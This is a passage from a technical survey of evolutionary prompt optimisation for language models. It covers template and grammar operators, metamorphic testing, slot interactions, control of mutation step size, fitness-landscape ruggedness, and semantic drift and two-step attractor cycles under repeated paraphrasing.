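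Crossover is simple when both parents fill the same template, because the program can swap whole fields instead of free sentences. Suppose the second parent is "For a new colleague, condense this email in three bullet points". Taking each of the three parts from either parent gives eight combinations, two of which are copies of the parents. If each part counts as one feature, this meets both of Radcliffe's requirements for crossover. The parts may still conflict in meaning, for example when the frame requires one line per decision and the format requires one sentence.

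### Genetic Auto-prompt

*Genetic Auto-prompt Learning for Pre-trained Code Intelligence Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) built a complete genetic algorithm on fields. Its models were small even for 2024, with 125 to 770 million parameters. The main one, CodeBERT, fills gaps in text and does not follow instructions, so a prompt for detecting faulty code looks like "This {code} is {answer}". A separate list maps the word that fills the answer gap to a verdict; "buggy" might count as faulty and "good" as sound.

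The program stores four fields: the words before the code, the words after it, the words that mean "faulty" and the words that mean "sound". It has three crossover operators and five mutation operators, and chooses uniformly at random within each type.

| Operator | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Crossover 1 | Exchanges the words before the code, or the words after it |
| Crossover 2 | Exchanges the words for one of the two verdicts |
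| Crossover 3 | Exchanges the whole frame but leaves the verdict words |
| Mutation 1 | Deletes several words from the frame and adds them to the word pool as one entry |
| Mutation 2 | Inserts an entry from the word pool into the frame |
| Mutation 3 | Reorders the code, the answer and the words around them |
| Mutation 4 | Deletes a verdict word |
| Mutation 5 | Adds a verdict word |

For example, the first crossover turns "This {code} is {answer}" and "The code {code} works {answer}" into "The code {code} is {answer}" and "This {code} works {answer}". The search keeps 20 prompts and mutates with probability 0.4. With a probability of 0.2, it soon settled on near-copies of the initial hand-written prompt, and with 0.8 it behaved much like random search.

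The best evolved prompt scored 56.19% on 2,732 C functions, compared with 54.10% for the best hand-written one. Both scores may be close to what the model would get by giving every function the same verdict. Scores of 45.86% and 54.14% each appear more than once, for different prompts and methods, and they add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the model did this in those runs. If so, always giving the more common verdict would score 54.14%, only about two points below the best evolved prompt.

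Removing the reordering mutation or either verdict mutation lowered accuracy almost to the level reached without a prompt. Feng and colleagues used a single random seed, so this is weak evidence about the individual operators. But the verdict words clearly mattered, since replacing "clean" with "indefective" in one hand-written prompt raised accuracy from 47.44% to 54.10%.

Fixed fields did not keep the prompts readable. The program drew its frame words at random from CodeBERT's vocabulary, and its winning prompt for summarising code, though structurally valid, began "ude layered sponsoring".

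### Grammars

A grammar extends the template idea by making parts optional or repeatable. Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025), in *Diverse Prompts*, use rules that amount to the following:

- A prompt consists of a request, a task entry and an answer instruction. A role may come first, and a call for step-by-step reasoning may follow the request.
- The request may include examples.
- The examples are either one example, or one example followed by more.
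- There are ten roles and ten reasoning instructions, which ask for one to ten steps.

Even with a limit of four examples, these rules allow 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 structures, counting "none" as an option for each part.

The search stores each prompt as the list of rule choices that produces it, such as P2, C6, S0, R0, X0, T3, E0, I0, rather than as text. Numbering starts at zero, so P2 selects the version with both a role and a reasoning instruction, C6 the seventh role, X0 a single example and T3 the fourth reasoning instruction. Mutation changes choices in the list, and there is no crossover. Every offspring has all its required parts in a permitted order. Explicit choices also make results easy to interpret. On a logical deduction task, for example, only prompts without examples scored well.

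Hazman and colleagues use a grammar to define edits to a prompt that a person has written. Their prompts have six sections: persona, task, output format, examples, context and reasoning instructions. Each candidate contains a small program of edits for each section, such as "swap phrases 2 and 5" or "paraphrase sentence 1". Mutation and crossover replace branches of these programs. The grammar guarantees that the resulting programs will run, but the prompts they produce may still be unusable, and many early candidates scored zero.

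The evolved prompts beat the hand-written ones in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. All the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. In one of the large gains, Llama3 8B rose from 39.1% to 73.3% on the hate-speech task. The worst result was on financial questions, where Gemma2 9B fell from 61.9% to 49.8%.

### Templates that generate tests

Templates can also generate test inputs for finding a model's failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced *CheckList*, which fills each template with every combination of listed values. "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives "I didn't love the food", "I can't say I like the service" and so on. This template makes every sentence negative, so nobody has to label them individually. One commercial sentiment classifier failed on 76.4% of them.

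*CheckList* also uses a masked language model to suggest slot values. For "I really {verb} the flight", the model suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user sorts into positive and negative lists. In a user study, people using *CheckList* wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

When the right answer depends on the slot values, the template must include a way to calculate it. *LPDS* (2026) describes GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 templates for school mathematics problems, each with variables, limits on their values and a step-by-step solution. An office version might be "An email lists {n} tasks, and {k} of them have deadlines. How many have none?" The limit k ≤ n excludes impossible questions, and the answer is n − k. *GSM-SEM* (2026) avoids the calculation by generating new versions of a problem that keep its final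 answer.

### Metamorphic testing

Some tests don't need a correct answer because they rely on a known relation between two inputs. In *CheckList*, an invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as naming a different city in a complaint to an airline. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

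Both types come from metamorphic testing, a software-testing method from 1998. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system under test. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfy the relation Rᵢ, then their outputs should satisfy Rₒ. For a program that squares numbers, the outputs should be equal when x₂ = −x₁. If the program returns different results for 3 and −3, it has a bug, and the tester can find it without knowing that the correct answer is 9.

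Changing "one sentence" to "three sentences" in the office prompt should not make the summary shorter. An evolutionary search can use violations of such expected relations as its fitness. The simplest case is reusing a parent's label after a synonym swap, but the method also works for mutations that change the meaning in a known way.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. They checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real failures. They sampled these equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may differ.

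Most false alarms came from faulty mutations. One typing-error operator turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise. Others arose when the program compared outputs. It treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory, though both can describe how Charles II was related to Charles I. *LLMORPH* (2026) provides the 36 relations as an open-source tool.

The method also misses errors that a model makes consistently. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the answer to the original input was wrong. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, a failure that a test on the original input alone would have missed.

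Security fuzzing, which feeds a system many altered inputs, also mutates templates, and its automatic results need similar checking. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), classifiers flagged 312 failures on mutated prompts, but people confirmed only 19 of them.

### Which slot caused the failure?

Named slots make it possible to trace a failure to its cause. Suppose an offspring differs from its parent in both format and audience, and does much worse. Testing the two prompts in between gives a factorial comparison, shown here with invented accuracies:

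| | In one sentence | In three bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| For a busy manager | 80% | 76% |
| For a new colleague | 78% | 50% |

Changing the format alone lowers the score by 4 points, and changing the audience alone lowers it by 2. If the effects added up, the offspring would score 74%. It scores 50%, so the remaining 24 points of the drop come from an interaction between the two slots. If three slots had changed, the full comparison would have eight prompts, six of them new.

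Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran such a comparison on 164 programming problems. They combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, which gives 27 prompts. For each combination of three changes, they calculated

I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

where Y is the accuracy with all three changes, Y₀ is the accuracy of the plain prompt, and each Δ is the effect of one change alone. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt scored 73.8%. Asking for JSON, a structured data format, added 5.5 points, and moderate urgency added 8.5. An expert persona cost 2.4. The sum predicts 85.4%, but the combination scored 73.2%, so I was −12.2 points. The combination was hardly worse than the plain prompt, but it lost all the gains that the separate changes had promised.

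All eight combinations fell short of their predictions on GPT-4o-mini, by 7.6 points on average. The average shortfall was 4.2 points on GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-4.1 showed no systematic shortfall. The larger shortfalls were in combinations with JSON on GPT-4o-mini and in combinations with XML, another structured format, on GPT-4o.

These figures are less certain than eight out of eight may look. The formula adds the plain prompt's score twice, so if that score is 2 points too low by chance, all eight interactions come out 4 points too low. The formula also combines the effects of pairs of changes with any effect specific to all three. Separating them requires the scores for each pair, which the full design provides.

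Testing every combination soon requires many tests. A covering array is a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of values, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. The office template needs at least 200 tests to pair each of 20 audiences with each of 10 formats. The same 200 tests also cover every pair that includes a frame if the audiences and formats are numbered consecutively and each test's frame is chosen by the remainder when the sum of its audience and format numbers is divided by 5.

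The saving depends on how one divides the prompt into slots. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes the same point about tests of image-and-text models. If audience and format formed a single slot with 200 values, covering every pair would take all 1,000 prompts. The 200 tests also contain only a fifth of the possible triples, so they would probably miss a failure that needs one particular combination of frame, audience and format.

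### What a template rules out

A search over slots can produce only prompts that fit the template. The template above has no slot for "Include any deadline", the rule that feedback-driven revision added to the office prompt, so mutating its 35 parts would never produce that rule. The second office prompt does not fit the template either, because it names no audience and has an extra rule about greetings.

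Hazman and colleagues' edits have a similar limit, since they can rearrange, shorten or reword the original prompt but not add new information. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) rewrites each of five sections separately but never reorders them, so it could not find the kind of improvement reordering seemed to bring in Genetic Auto-prompt.

Kulin and colleagues suggest letting a language model invent new segment types during the search. A simpler option is to add one open slot for "other instructions", which a proposer can fill freely. The slot could hold the rule about deadlines, but it could also hold text that contradicts the other slots, so the program would have to check its contents as it would any free text.

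## How large a change should one step make, and can its size be controlled?

Replacing one value in a template is usually a small step, whereas a proposer that rewrites a prompt freely may change one word or all of them. Very small steps rarely bring a noticeable improvement, and very large ones lose what made the parent good. A search therefore needs a way to measure the size of its steps and, ideally, to control it.

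### Small steps, large steps and the quality of the parent

Bit strings show both problems exactly. Suppose a ten-bit string's fitness is its number of 1s, and mutation flips each bit independently with the same probability. The table gives the chance that an offspring is fitter than its parent.

| Chance of flipping each bit | Parent with eight 1s | Parent with five 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
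| 0.1 | 8.6% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 37.7% |

At a mutation rate of 0.01, about 90% of the offspring are exact copies, so the search stalls. At 0.5, all 1,024 strings are equally likely whatever the parent was, so mutation is just random sampling. Random sampling is more likely to improve on a mediocre parent than on a good one, which is a reason to take large steps early in a search and smaller ones later.

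Changes to prompts have the same two extremes. Changing "email" to "e-mail" in the office prompt will hardly alter any summary. Even if it raised accuracy by half a point, a test on 100 examples could not detect the gain. At the other extreme, a proposer told to start over returns whatever it would have written without the parent.

Large steps may do harm mainly because they succeed less often. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* compares 15 proposers on eight tasks. Proposers whose offspring were further from their parents tended to reach lower final fitness, by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of distance, after controlling for how well the proposer solved the task without evolution. This association disappeared when the analysis included how often offspring beat their parents, which suggests that large steps don't harm a proposer's results if they succeed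 often. The evidence is correlational, and only two of the eight tasks involved prompts.

### Changes in text, meaning and behaviour

The size of a step depends on what one measures. Edit distance measures the change in text, and embedding similarity estimates the change in meaning. To measure the change in behaviour, one can run parent and offspring on the same inputs and count how often the target's answers differ.

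The amount an edit changes the text can differ greatly from the amount it changes the answers. Changing "Leave out greetings" to "Leave in greetings" should change the answer for every email that contains a greeting, while a complete rewording that keeps the meaning might change very few answers.

Comparing fitness scores cannot replace comparing behaviour either. Two prompts that each get 80 of 100 questions right may give identical answers, or they may fail on entirely different questions and so disagree on at least 40 answers.

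Locality is the degree to which small changes in text produce small changes in behaviour or fitness. A program can control the size of its steps by limiting how much text changes if locality is high, but if locality is low, offspring may behave very differently from their parents despite the limit.

### Limiting the number of edits

Several optimisers still limit how much the text can change in one step, because edits are easy to count. *SkillOpt* (2026) improves skills, which are instruction documents for AI agents. A model proposes additions, deletions and replacements, ranks them by expected benefit, and applies only the top few. The table shows test scores under different limits.

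| Edits allowed per step | Question answering | Spreadsheets | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
| No limit | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |

Scores show no clear trend as the limit rises from one edit to sixteen. Removing the limit gave the lowest score in question answering, but not in the other two columns. Much of the variation may be noise, since a limit of four edits scored 56.5 in mathematics in this comparison and 61.3 in another.

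*DUET* (2026) lowers the edit limit during the run. After j of J planned updates, the limit is 3 + cos(πj/J), rounded to a whole number, so it falls from four edits at the start to three halfway and two at the end. Each unbroken block of changed tokens counts as one edit. If a revision exceeds the limit, the proposer gets one chance to shrink it. The program accepts the second attempt if it has no more edits than the first, even if it is still over the limit. The first update has no limit, so that a search can start from an empty prompt.

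*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out two weaknesses of counting edits. One edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large change. As an example of the first, *SkillOpt*'s skill for answering questions about office documents grew from 145 tokens to 883 in a run that accepted only one update.

### Measuring how rugged the landscape is

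Researchers call a fitness landscape smooth if similar candidates have similar fitness, and rugged if they often don't. The classical test, which *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) describes, is a random walk. A program moves repeatedly from a candidate to a random neighbour, records the fitness each time, and calculates the correlation ρ between fitness values one step apart. The correlation length is −1/ln ρ, which is about 9.5 steps if ρ is 0.9 and 1.4 steps if ρ is 0.5. The result depends on the operator as well as the task, because the neighbours are the texts the operator can reach in one step.

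The semivariogram, a tool from geostatistics, needs no walk and works on any collection of scored prompts. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied it to prompts from their own optimisation runs. They grouped pairs of prompts by embedding distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and calculated for each group

γ(d) = the sum of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over all pairs at distance d, divided by twice the number of pairs

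where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two prompts' accuracies. Suppose two pairs at a distance of 0.1 differ in accuracy by 2 and 4 points. Then γ(0.1) = (4 + 16)/4 = 5. If two pairs at a distance of 0.5 differ by 6 and 8 points, γ(0.5) = (36 + 64)/4 = 25. Dividing by two makes the curve level off at the ordinary variance of the scores once distance no longer matters.

Zhu and colleagues preferred the semivariogram to calculating correlations directly because prompts written with the same strategy form clusters, each with its own average accuracy. Comparing every prompt with one overall average then produces spurious negative correlations. The semivariogram is less sensitive to these clusters because it uses only differences within pairs of prompts.

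They then fitted the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − exp(−d/a))

Here c₀ represents measurement noise, c₁ is the variation that depends on distance, and a is the range. A long range means a smooth landscape. Under this model, apart from the noise, the accuracies of two prompts at distance d have a correlation of exp(−d/a). Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracy is effectively uncorrelated, but the correlation is still 0.37 at d = a and falls to 0.05 only at d = 3a.

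The fitted range was 0.663 on FiNER, where the model labels financial terms; 0.174 on Formula, where it turns descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions; and 0.180 on AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in everyday apps. After a step of 0.1, the correlation is therefore 0.86 on FiNER but only about 0.56 on the other two. After a step of 0.3, it is 0.64 on FiNER and less than 0.2 on the others.

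Based on the fitted variances, two prompts 0.1 apart typically differ in accuracy by at least 2.3 points on FiNER and 5.5 points on Formula. A cautious rewording on FiNER will therefore often change accuracy too little to detect in a modest test, while a step of the same size on Formula could raise or lower it substantially.

These distances apply only to the embedding model that Zhu and colleagues used, because similarity scales differ between models. The 58 to 96 prompts they sampled per task had also survived selection, so the ranges may not hold for prompts in general.

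### Does ruggedness decide which search works best?

Zhu and colleagues also compared three searches on these tasks. Each ran for ten rounds, wrote three offspring per round, and replaced the best prompt only if an offspring scored higher. They differed in how they wrote the offspring:

- **Error-informed random search** gives the proposer the best prompt and a summary of its errors, and samples at a temperature of 0.9.
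- **Genetic search** writes one offspring per round by crossing two parents and two by mutating single parents, at a temperature of 0.7. The proposer again sees summaries of errors.
- **Agent-guided search**, called SAGE, has AI agents write and run programs that look for patterns in the errors. They propose eight explanations, investigate five, and write new prompts based on three of the investigations.

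The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs per method.

| Task | Fitted range | Starting prompt | Random search | Genetic search | Agent-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.174 | 67.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| AppWorld | 0.180 | 63.7% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| FiNER | 0.663 | 70.7% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% |

Ruggedness did not predict which method would win, since Formula and AppWorld are almost equally rugged, yet agent-guided search came first on one and genetic search on the other. Zhu and colleagues think the type of error matters more, because careful diagnosis helps when errors cascade through a chain of reasoning but not when they are simple procedural errors.

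The margins are too small to settle this. Agent-guided search won on Formula by one point, or two of the 200 test questions, and lost on AppWorld by about one of 168 tasks. With three runs per method, the order could easily change. All three searches beat the starting prompt by far more than they differed from one another. None of them controlled the size of its steps, so the comparison does not show which step size suits which landscape.

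Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, varied the step size for prompts that asked a Llama 3.2 model to detect errors in short statements. One set of 1,024 prompts covered every combination of ten error types to watch for, in otherwise identical wording. A second set of 1,000 came from a search for prompts as different from one another as possible. Random walks started at the 50 worst prompts in each set, and each step moved to another prompt within a maximum distance. Hintze recorded the best accuracy each walk reached.

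On the uniform set, the average best accuracy rose from 0.458 to 0.61 with steps of at most 0.063. On the varied set, average best accuracy stayed near 0.086 until the maximum step reached about 0.4 to 0.5, then rose to 0.54. Hintze concludes that small edits cannot escape poor regions of a rugged landscape.

The experiment's design partly explains this result. A walk ended if no prompt lay within the maximum distance, and the closest prompts in the varied set were 0.102 apart, so smaller steps were impossible in that set. With a very large maximum, a walk could jump to any prompt in the set, which is random sampling. The high scores at large steps therefore show that a starting point among the 50 worst prompts is easy to improve on, much like the parent with five 1s.

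The experiment does show that measured ruggedness depends on how one collects the prompts. With the same task and model, the correlation in accuracy fell steadily with distance in the uniform set but peaked at a distance of about 0.3 in the varied set.

### Asking the proposer for a step of a given size

The prompt could specify how much the proposer should change. Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024) tried this on code in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, asking for changes to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of a program. GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes whatever the request, but GPT-4o roughly followed it. Among the hand-written instructions, GPT-4o did best with the most detailed one, which stated how many lines to change and how many to leave alone.

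Yin and colleagues then drew the number of lines to change, k, at random with probability proportional to k^−1.5, up to half the program, so that most changes are small but a few are large. In a 100-line program, about 43% of mutations would change a single line and 16% would change ten or more. With GPT-4o and the detailed instruction, this improved programs faster than the usual request to "refine or redesign" them. It did not help with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose edits had not followed the requested sizes.

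Controlling the number of changed lines does not control how much the program's behaviour changes. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2027) trains a proposer to control the change in behaviour instead. The candidates are trading policies, which are rules written in English for when to buy and sell. A language model translates each policy into a program, which runs on hourly historical prices. For each hour, the program outputs four yes-or-no signals, which are whether to enter or leave a bet that the price will rise, and whether to enter or leave a bet that it will fall. The displacement between parent and offspring is the share of hours in which at least one signal differs, so a difference in 600 of 6,000 hours is a displacement of 0.1.

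The training data came from damaging good policies:

1. A program made random valid edits to a successful policy and kept those that reduced its performance, which gave a chain of worsening versions.
2. Reading one, two or four links of the chain backwards gave a parent and an improved offspring.
3. Running both on the same prices gave their displacement. The researchers labelled it low below 0.165, high above 0.466, and medium in between, and left out pairs close to a boundary.
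4. A language model described both versions in English.

Siper and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on 13,551 of these mutations, along with examples of translation between English and code. In this supervised stage, the model learned to write the improved offspring from the parent and the label.

They then used preference training, which shows the model two offspring of the same parent. The preferred one has a displacement close to the centre of the requested category, and the other falls outside that category. The loss for each pair is

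−ln σ(0.3Δ − 0.2m), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Δ is how much this stage has raised the log-probability of the preferred offspring relative to the other, and m lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the gap between the two offspring's displacements. Lowering the loss means raising Δ, and the pressure to raise it is stronger when the gap is wide.

Siper and colleagues compared seven mutation systems, running 36 searches of 1,000 evaluations with each. The table shows three of the systems. The first correlation is between the requested strength and the resulting displacement. The other columns use the Sharpe ratio, which is average return relative to its variability.

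| Proposer | Correlation of requested and realised strength | Best validation score so far, averaged over the search | Mean score on later, unseen prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength labels alone | 0.018 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| After supervised training | 0.310 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| After preference training | 0.824 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The words "low", "medium" and "high" had almost no effect until the model had learned what they meant in terms of behaviour. Preference training gave stronger control than supervised training alone in all 36 matched comparisons. However, the control is only by category, as medium requests gave a wide spread of displacements and high requests often approached the maximum.

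The type of edit changed with the requested strength. Changes to numerical settings made up 86.4% of low-strength edits, 35.5% of medium ones and 0.46% of high ones. For a rule that buys when the 20-hour average price rises above the 50-hour average, a low-strength edit might change 20 to 22. High-strength edits more often replaced one indicator with another or reversed a comparison.

Searches with better control of step size progressed faster on the validation data, but their average results on unseen prices were no better. The faster progress does not prove that controlling step size helps, because every search requested all three strengths equally often instead of choosing a suitable one at each stage. Preference training may also have improved the proposer in other ways.

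Mutating in English had a modest advantage over mutating in code. It reached 0.75 on the second measure, while a model with the same training that wrote code reached 0.69. English mutations also had higher locality than a hand-designed operator that edits code directly. The rank correlation between the size of the change in the program and the displacement was 0.88 for English mutations and 0.44 for direct edits. Offspring did drastically worse than their parents in 9% of cases with English mutations and 14% with direct edits.

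### What does not carry over to prompts

Unlike a trading program, which always gives the same signals for the same prices, a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run, so a prompt can have a positive displacement from itself. Suppose two runs of the parent disagree on 10% of emails, and an offspring disagrees with the parent on 15%. Run-to-run variation probably accounts for most of that 15%. With 100 emails, the standard error of the 15% is about 3.6 points, so even the remaining 5 points could be chance.

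Summaries are also harder to compare than yes-or-no signals, because two summaries usually differ in wording even when they mean the same thing. The program needs a rule for deciding which differences count, such as two-way entailment, and that rule is sometimes wrong.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Siper and colleagues measured about 45,000 mutations, each over thousands of hours of price data, which takes little computation for a small program. Running the offspring of that many prompt mutations on just 50 emails each would take more than two million model calls.

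### Calibrating an operator on a prompt task

A practitioner can still check an operator without training a model. The purpose is to find out whether different instructions to the proposer produce steps of different sizes in behaviour. For the office prompts, this could work as follows:

1. Set aside 50 emails that play no part in scoring fitness, and set the target's temperature to zero to reduce random variation.
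2. Decide what counts as a different answer, for example a summary that fails two-way entailment with the parent's summary.
3. Run four parent prompts twice each. The disagreement between the two runs is the noise level.
4. Write three instructions that ask for steps of different sizes, and generate five offspring per parent with each.
5. Have the proposer write five prompts from the task description alone. Their disagreement with the parents shows how far a step goes when it ignores the parent altogether.
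6. Run all these prompts on the 50 emails and compare the average disagreements.

This involves 73 runs of 50 emails, or 3,650 calls to the target, plus the cost of comparing the answers. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Prompt compared with the parent | Normalised edit distance | Emails with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| The parent, run again | 0 | 6% |
| "Change one phrase" | 0.15 | 9% |
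| "Reword the whole prompt" | 0.80 | 10% |
| "Try a different approach" | 0.90 | 47% |
| Written without the parent | 0.95 | 50% |

In this example, rewording the whole prompt changes far more text than changing one phrase but has almost the same effect on behaviour, and both effects are close to the noise level. The third instruction changes behaviour almost as much as ignoring the parent would. The operator therefore has no medium-sized step, and the practitioner could try a fourth instruction, such as "Add or remove one requirement".

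The practitioner should next measure how often each instruction produces a real improvement, which matters more than distance. Small gains are hard to distinguish from luck, so the practitioner should retest the apparent winners on new examples. Comparing the results for a poor parent and a good one would also show whether the best step shrinks as prompts improve, as it does for bit strings. A search can then mostly use the instruction that improves good parents most reliably and occasionally use one that asks for a larger change, or it can adjust the mix as it runs.

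Calibrating each step does not limit how much a text changes over many generations, and the wording of the instruction also affects the result of repeated rewriting. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends recording a prompt's total length and cumulative change, and measuring changes in behaviour on a separate set of inputs. The 50 emails can also serve as that set if the program runs the current best prompt on them every few rounds and compares its answers with those of the first ancestor.

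## What happens to meaning and variety when rewriting is repeated?

A mutation that looks harmless in one step can cause problems when repeated over many generations. The meaning can move away from that of the original text, which is called semantic drift, or the wording can collapse into a few recurring forms, so that the search wastes computation on texts it has already produced. The same lineage can do both, drifting for a while and then settling into an attractor far from the original text.

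### How small changes add up

A proposer might rewrite the first office prompt four times like this:

1. Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager.
2. Summarise this email briefly for a busy manager.
3. Give a busy manager the gist of this email.
4. Tell a busy manager what matters in this email.
5. Tell a busy manager what to do about this email.

Each version is a plausible rewording of the one before it, but the second drops the one-sentence limit, and the fifth asks for advice instead of a summary. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one might approve them all.

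Embedding similarity behaves in the same way. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and each of ten mutations produces an offspring with a similarity of 0.95 to its parent. The offspring's vector is 0.95 times the parent's vector plus a step of length 0.31 at right angles to it. If these steps are independent and random in direction, they move the text towards the ancestor as often as away from it, and their average effect is zero. Each mutation therefore multiplies the expected similarity to the ancestor by 0.95, which gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, after ten mutations. A program that only requires a similarity of 0.9 to the parent would accept every one of these offspring. To keep the expected similarity to the ancestor at 0.9 after ten mutations, each offspring would need a similarity of about 0.99 to its parent.

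Real steps may not be independent, and then the similarity between the first text and the last can take almost any value. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the worst case. If two steps turn the vector by angles a and b, the similarity is at least cos a cos b − sin a sin b. For two steps of 0.95, that is 0.9025 − 0.0975 = 0.805. Each such step turns the vector by about 18 degrees, so five steps in the same direction reduce the similarity to about zero. If every second step undoes the one before, the similarity returns to 1. To measure the total change, a program therefore has to compare each offspring with the ancestor directly, which takes one stored vector and one extra cosine.

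### Details disappear first

Repeated rewriting tends to damage fine detail before it damages the gist. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a language model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time working from its previous output. Classifiers trained on the rewritten notes stayed about as good at predicting hospital readmission but became steadily worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details. In a prompt, the equivalent details are rules such as "Leave out greetings".

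Stronger models lose content too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to long working documents from 52 professions. After 20 interactions, even the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Spread evenly, that would be 1.4% per interaction, but the errors were sparse and severe, so most individual edits probably looked fine. Because the documents were long, the percentage is a poor guide to how fast a two-sentence prompt would lose content.

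Varying the operator does not necessarily preserve a text's meaning. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that adding languages or models often increased the distortion. Switching models, an obvious way to keep the wording varied, may therefore distort the meaning more.

### Two-step cycles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied collapse by having models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The main English test used 1,000 human-written sentences. In each round, the program generated ten candidate paraphrases and continued from the most probable one.

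The texts soon began to alternate between two forms. In one example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrote a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. The versions from rounds 7 and 9 differed by one word, and both called the filibuster a "safeguard" that stops 51 senators from "dominating" the minority. The round 8 version used "protection" and "overpowering" instead.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues compare each text with the one two rounds earlier:

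τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) for i = 3 to 15

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the normalised edit distance. Perfect alternation gives τ = 1. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the full tables of distances are needed to tell the two cases apart. In those tables, texts from even rounds resemble each other, as do texts from odd rounds.

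One likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. With each round, the text became easier to predict from the one before it and the one after it, until the model had few other options. Other reversible tasks behaved similarly. With GPT-4o-mini, τ was 0.80 for paraphrasing paragraphs, 0.86 for polishing them and 0.87 for translating them back and forth between English and Chinese.

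The cycles were hard to break:

- Choosing at random among four instructions left the cycle in place, as did alternating among four models.
- Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the texts differ more but did not remove the pattern.
- A long instruction that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67.
- Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words.
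- Requiring each paraphrase to differ from the previous two texts produced a cycle of three.

Continuing from a random candidate instead of the most probable one was the best trade-off, because it weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Always taking the least probable candidate weakened the cycle further but moved the texts further from the original.

That result also suggests that the basic set-up exaggerates the problem, because most evolutionary searches do not generate ten offspring and keep the most likely one. The models also all date from 2024. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) ran longer chains that sampled one paraphrase per step. At a temperature of zero, a chain must cycle once any text repeats, because the same input always gives the same output. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue"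 and "We start with a prologue". With GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.7, the first 50 steps produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences, depending on the source of the texts. Between steps 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence that was new to that chain.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues count a sentence as new if a single character differs, while Wang and colleagues measure how much of the text has changed. Most of the longer chains also spent an estimated 62% to 74% of their time on their ten or so most frequent sentences. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred exactly, but individual sentences within them often did, so a long prompt can look new at every step while its sentences repeat.

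Cycling can even limit drift. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, similarity to the original dropped at the first paraphrase and then mostly held steady, instead of shrinking by a constant factor each time. The models that cycled most also kept the meaning best. However, a text can still lose meaning while its similarity holds steady. One text began by calling Australia "the best country in the world" and said that its shops sold foreign goods made locally. The first paraphrase said only that the goods were available there, and by the fifth, Australia was only one of the most remarkable places in the world.

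### Attractors in length and tone

Properties such as length can also settle, even if the wording stays varied. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and five chains per text. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

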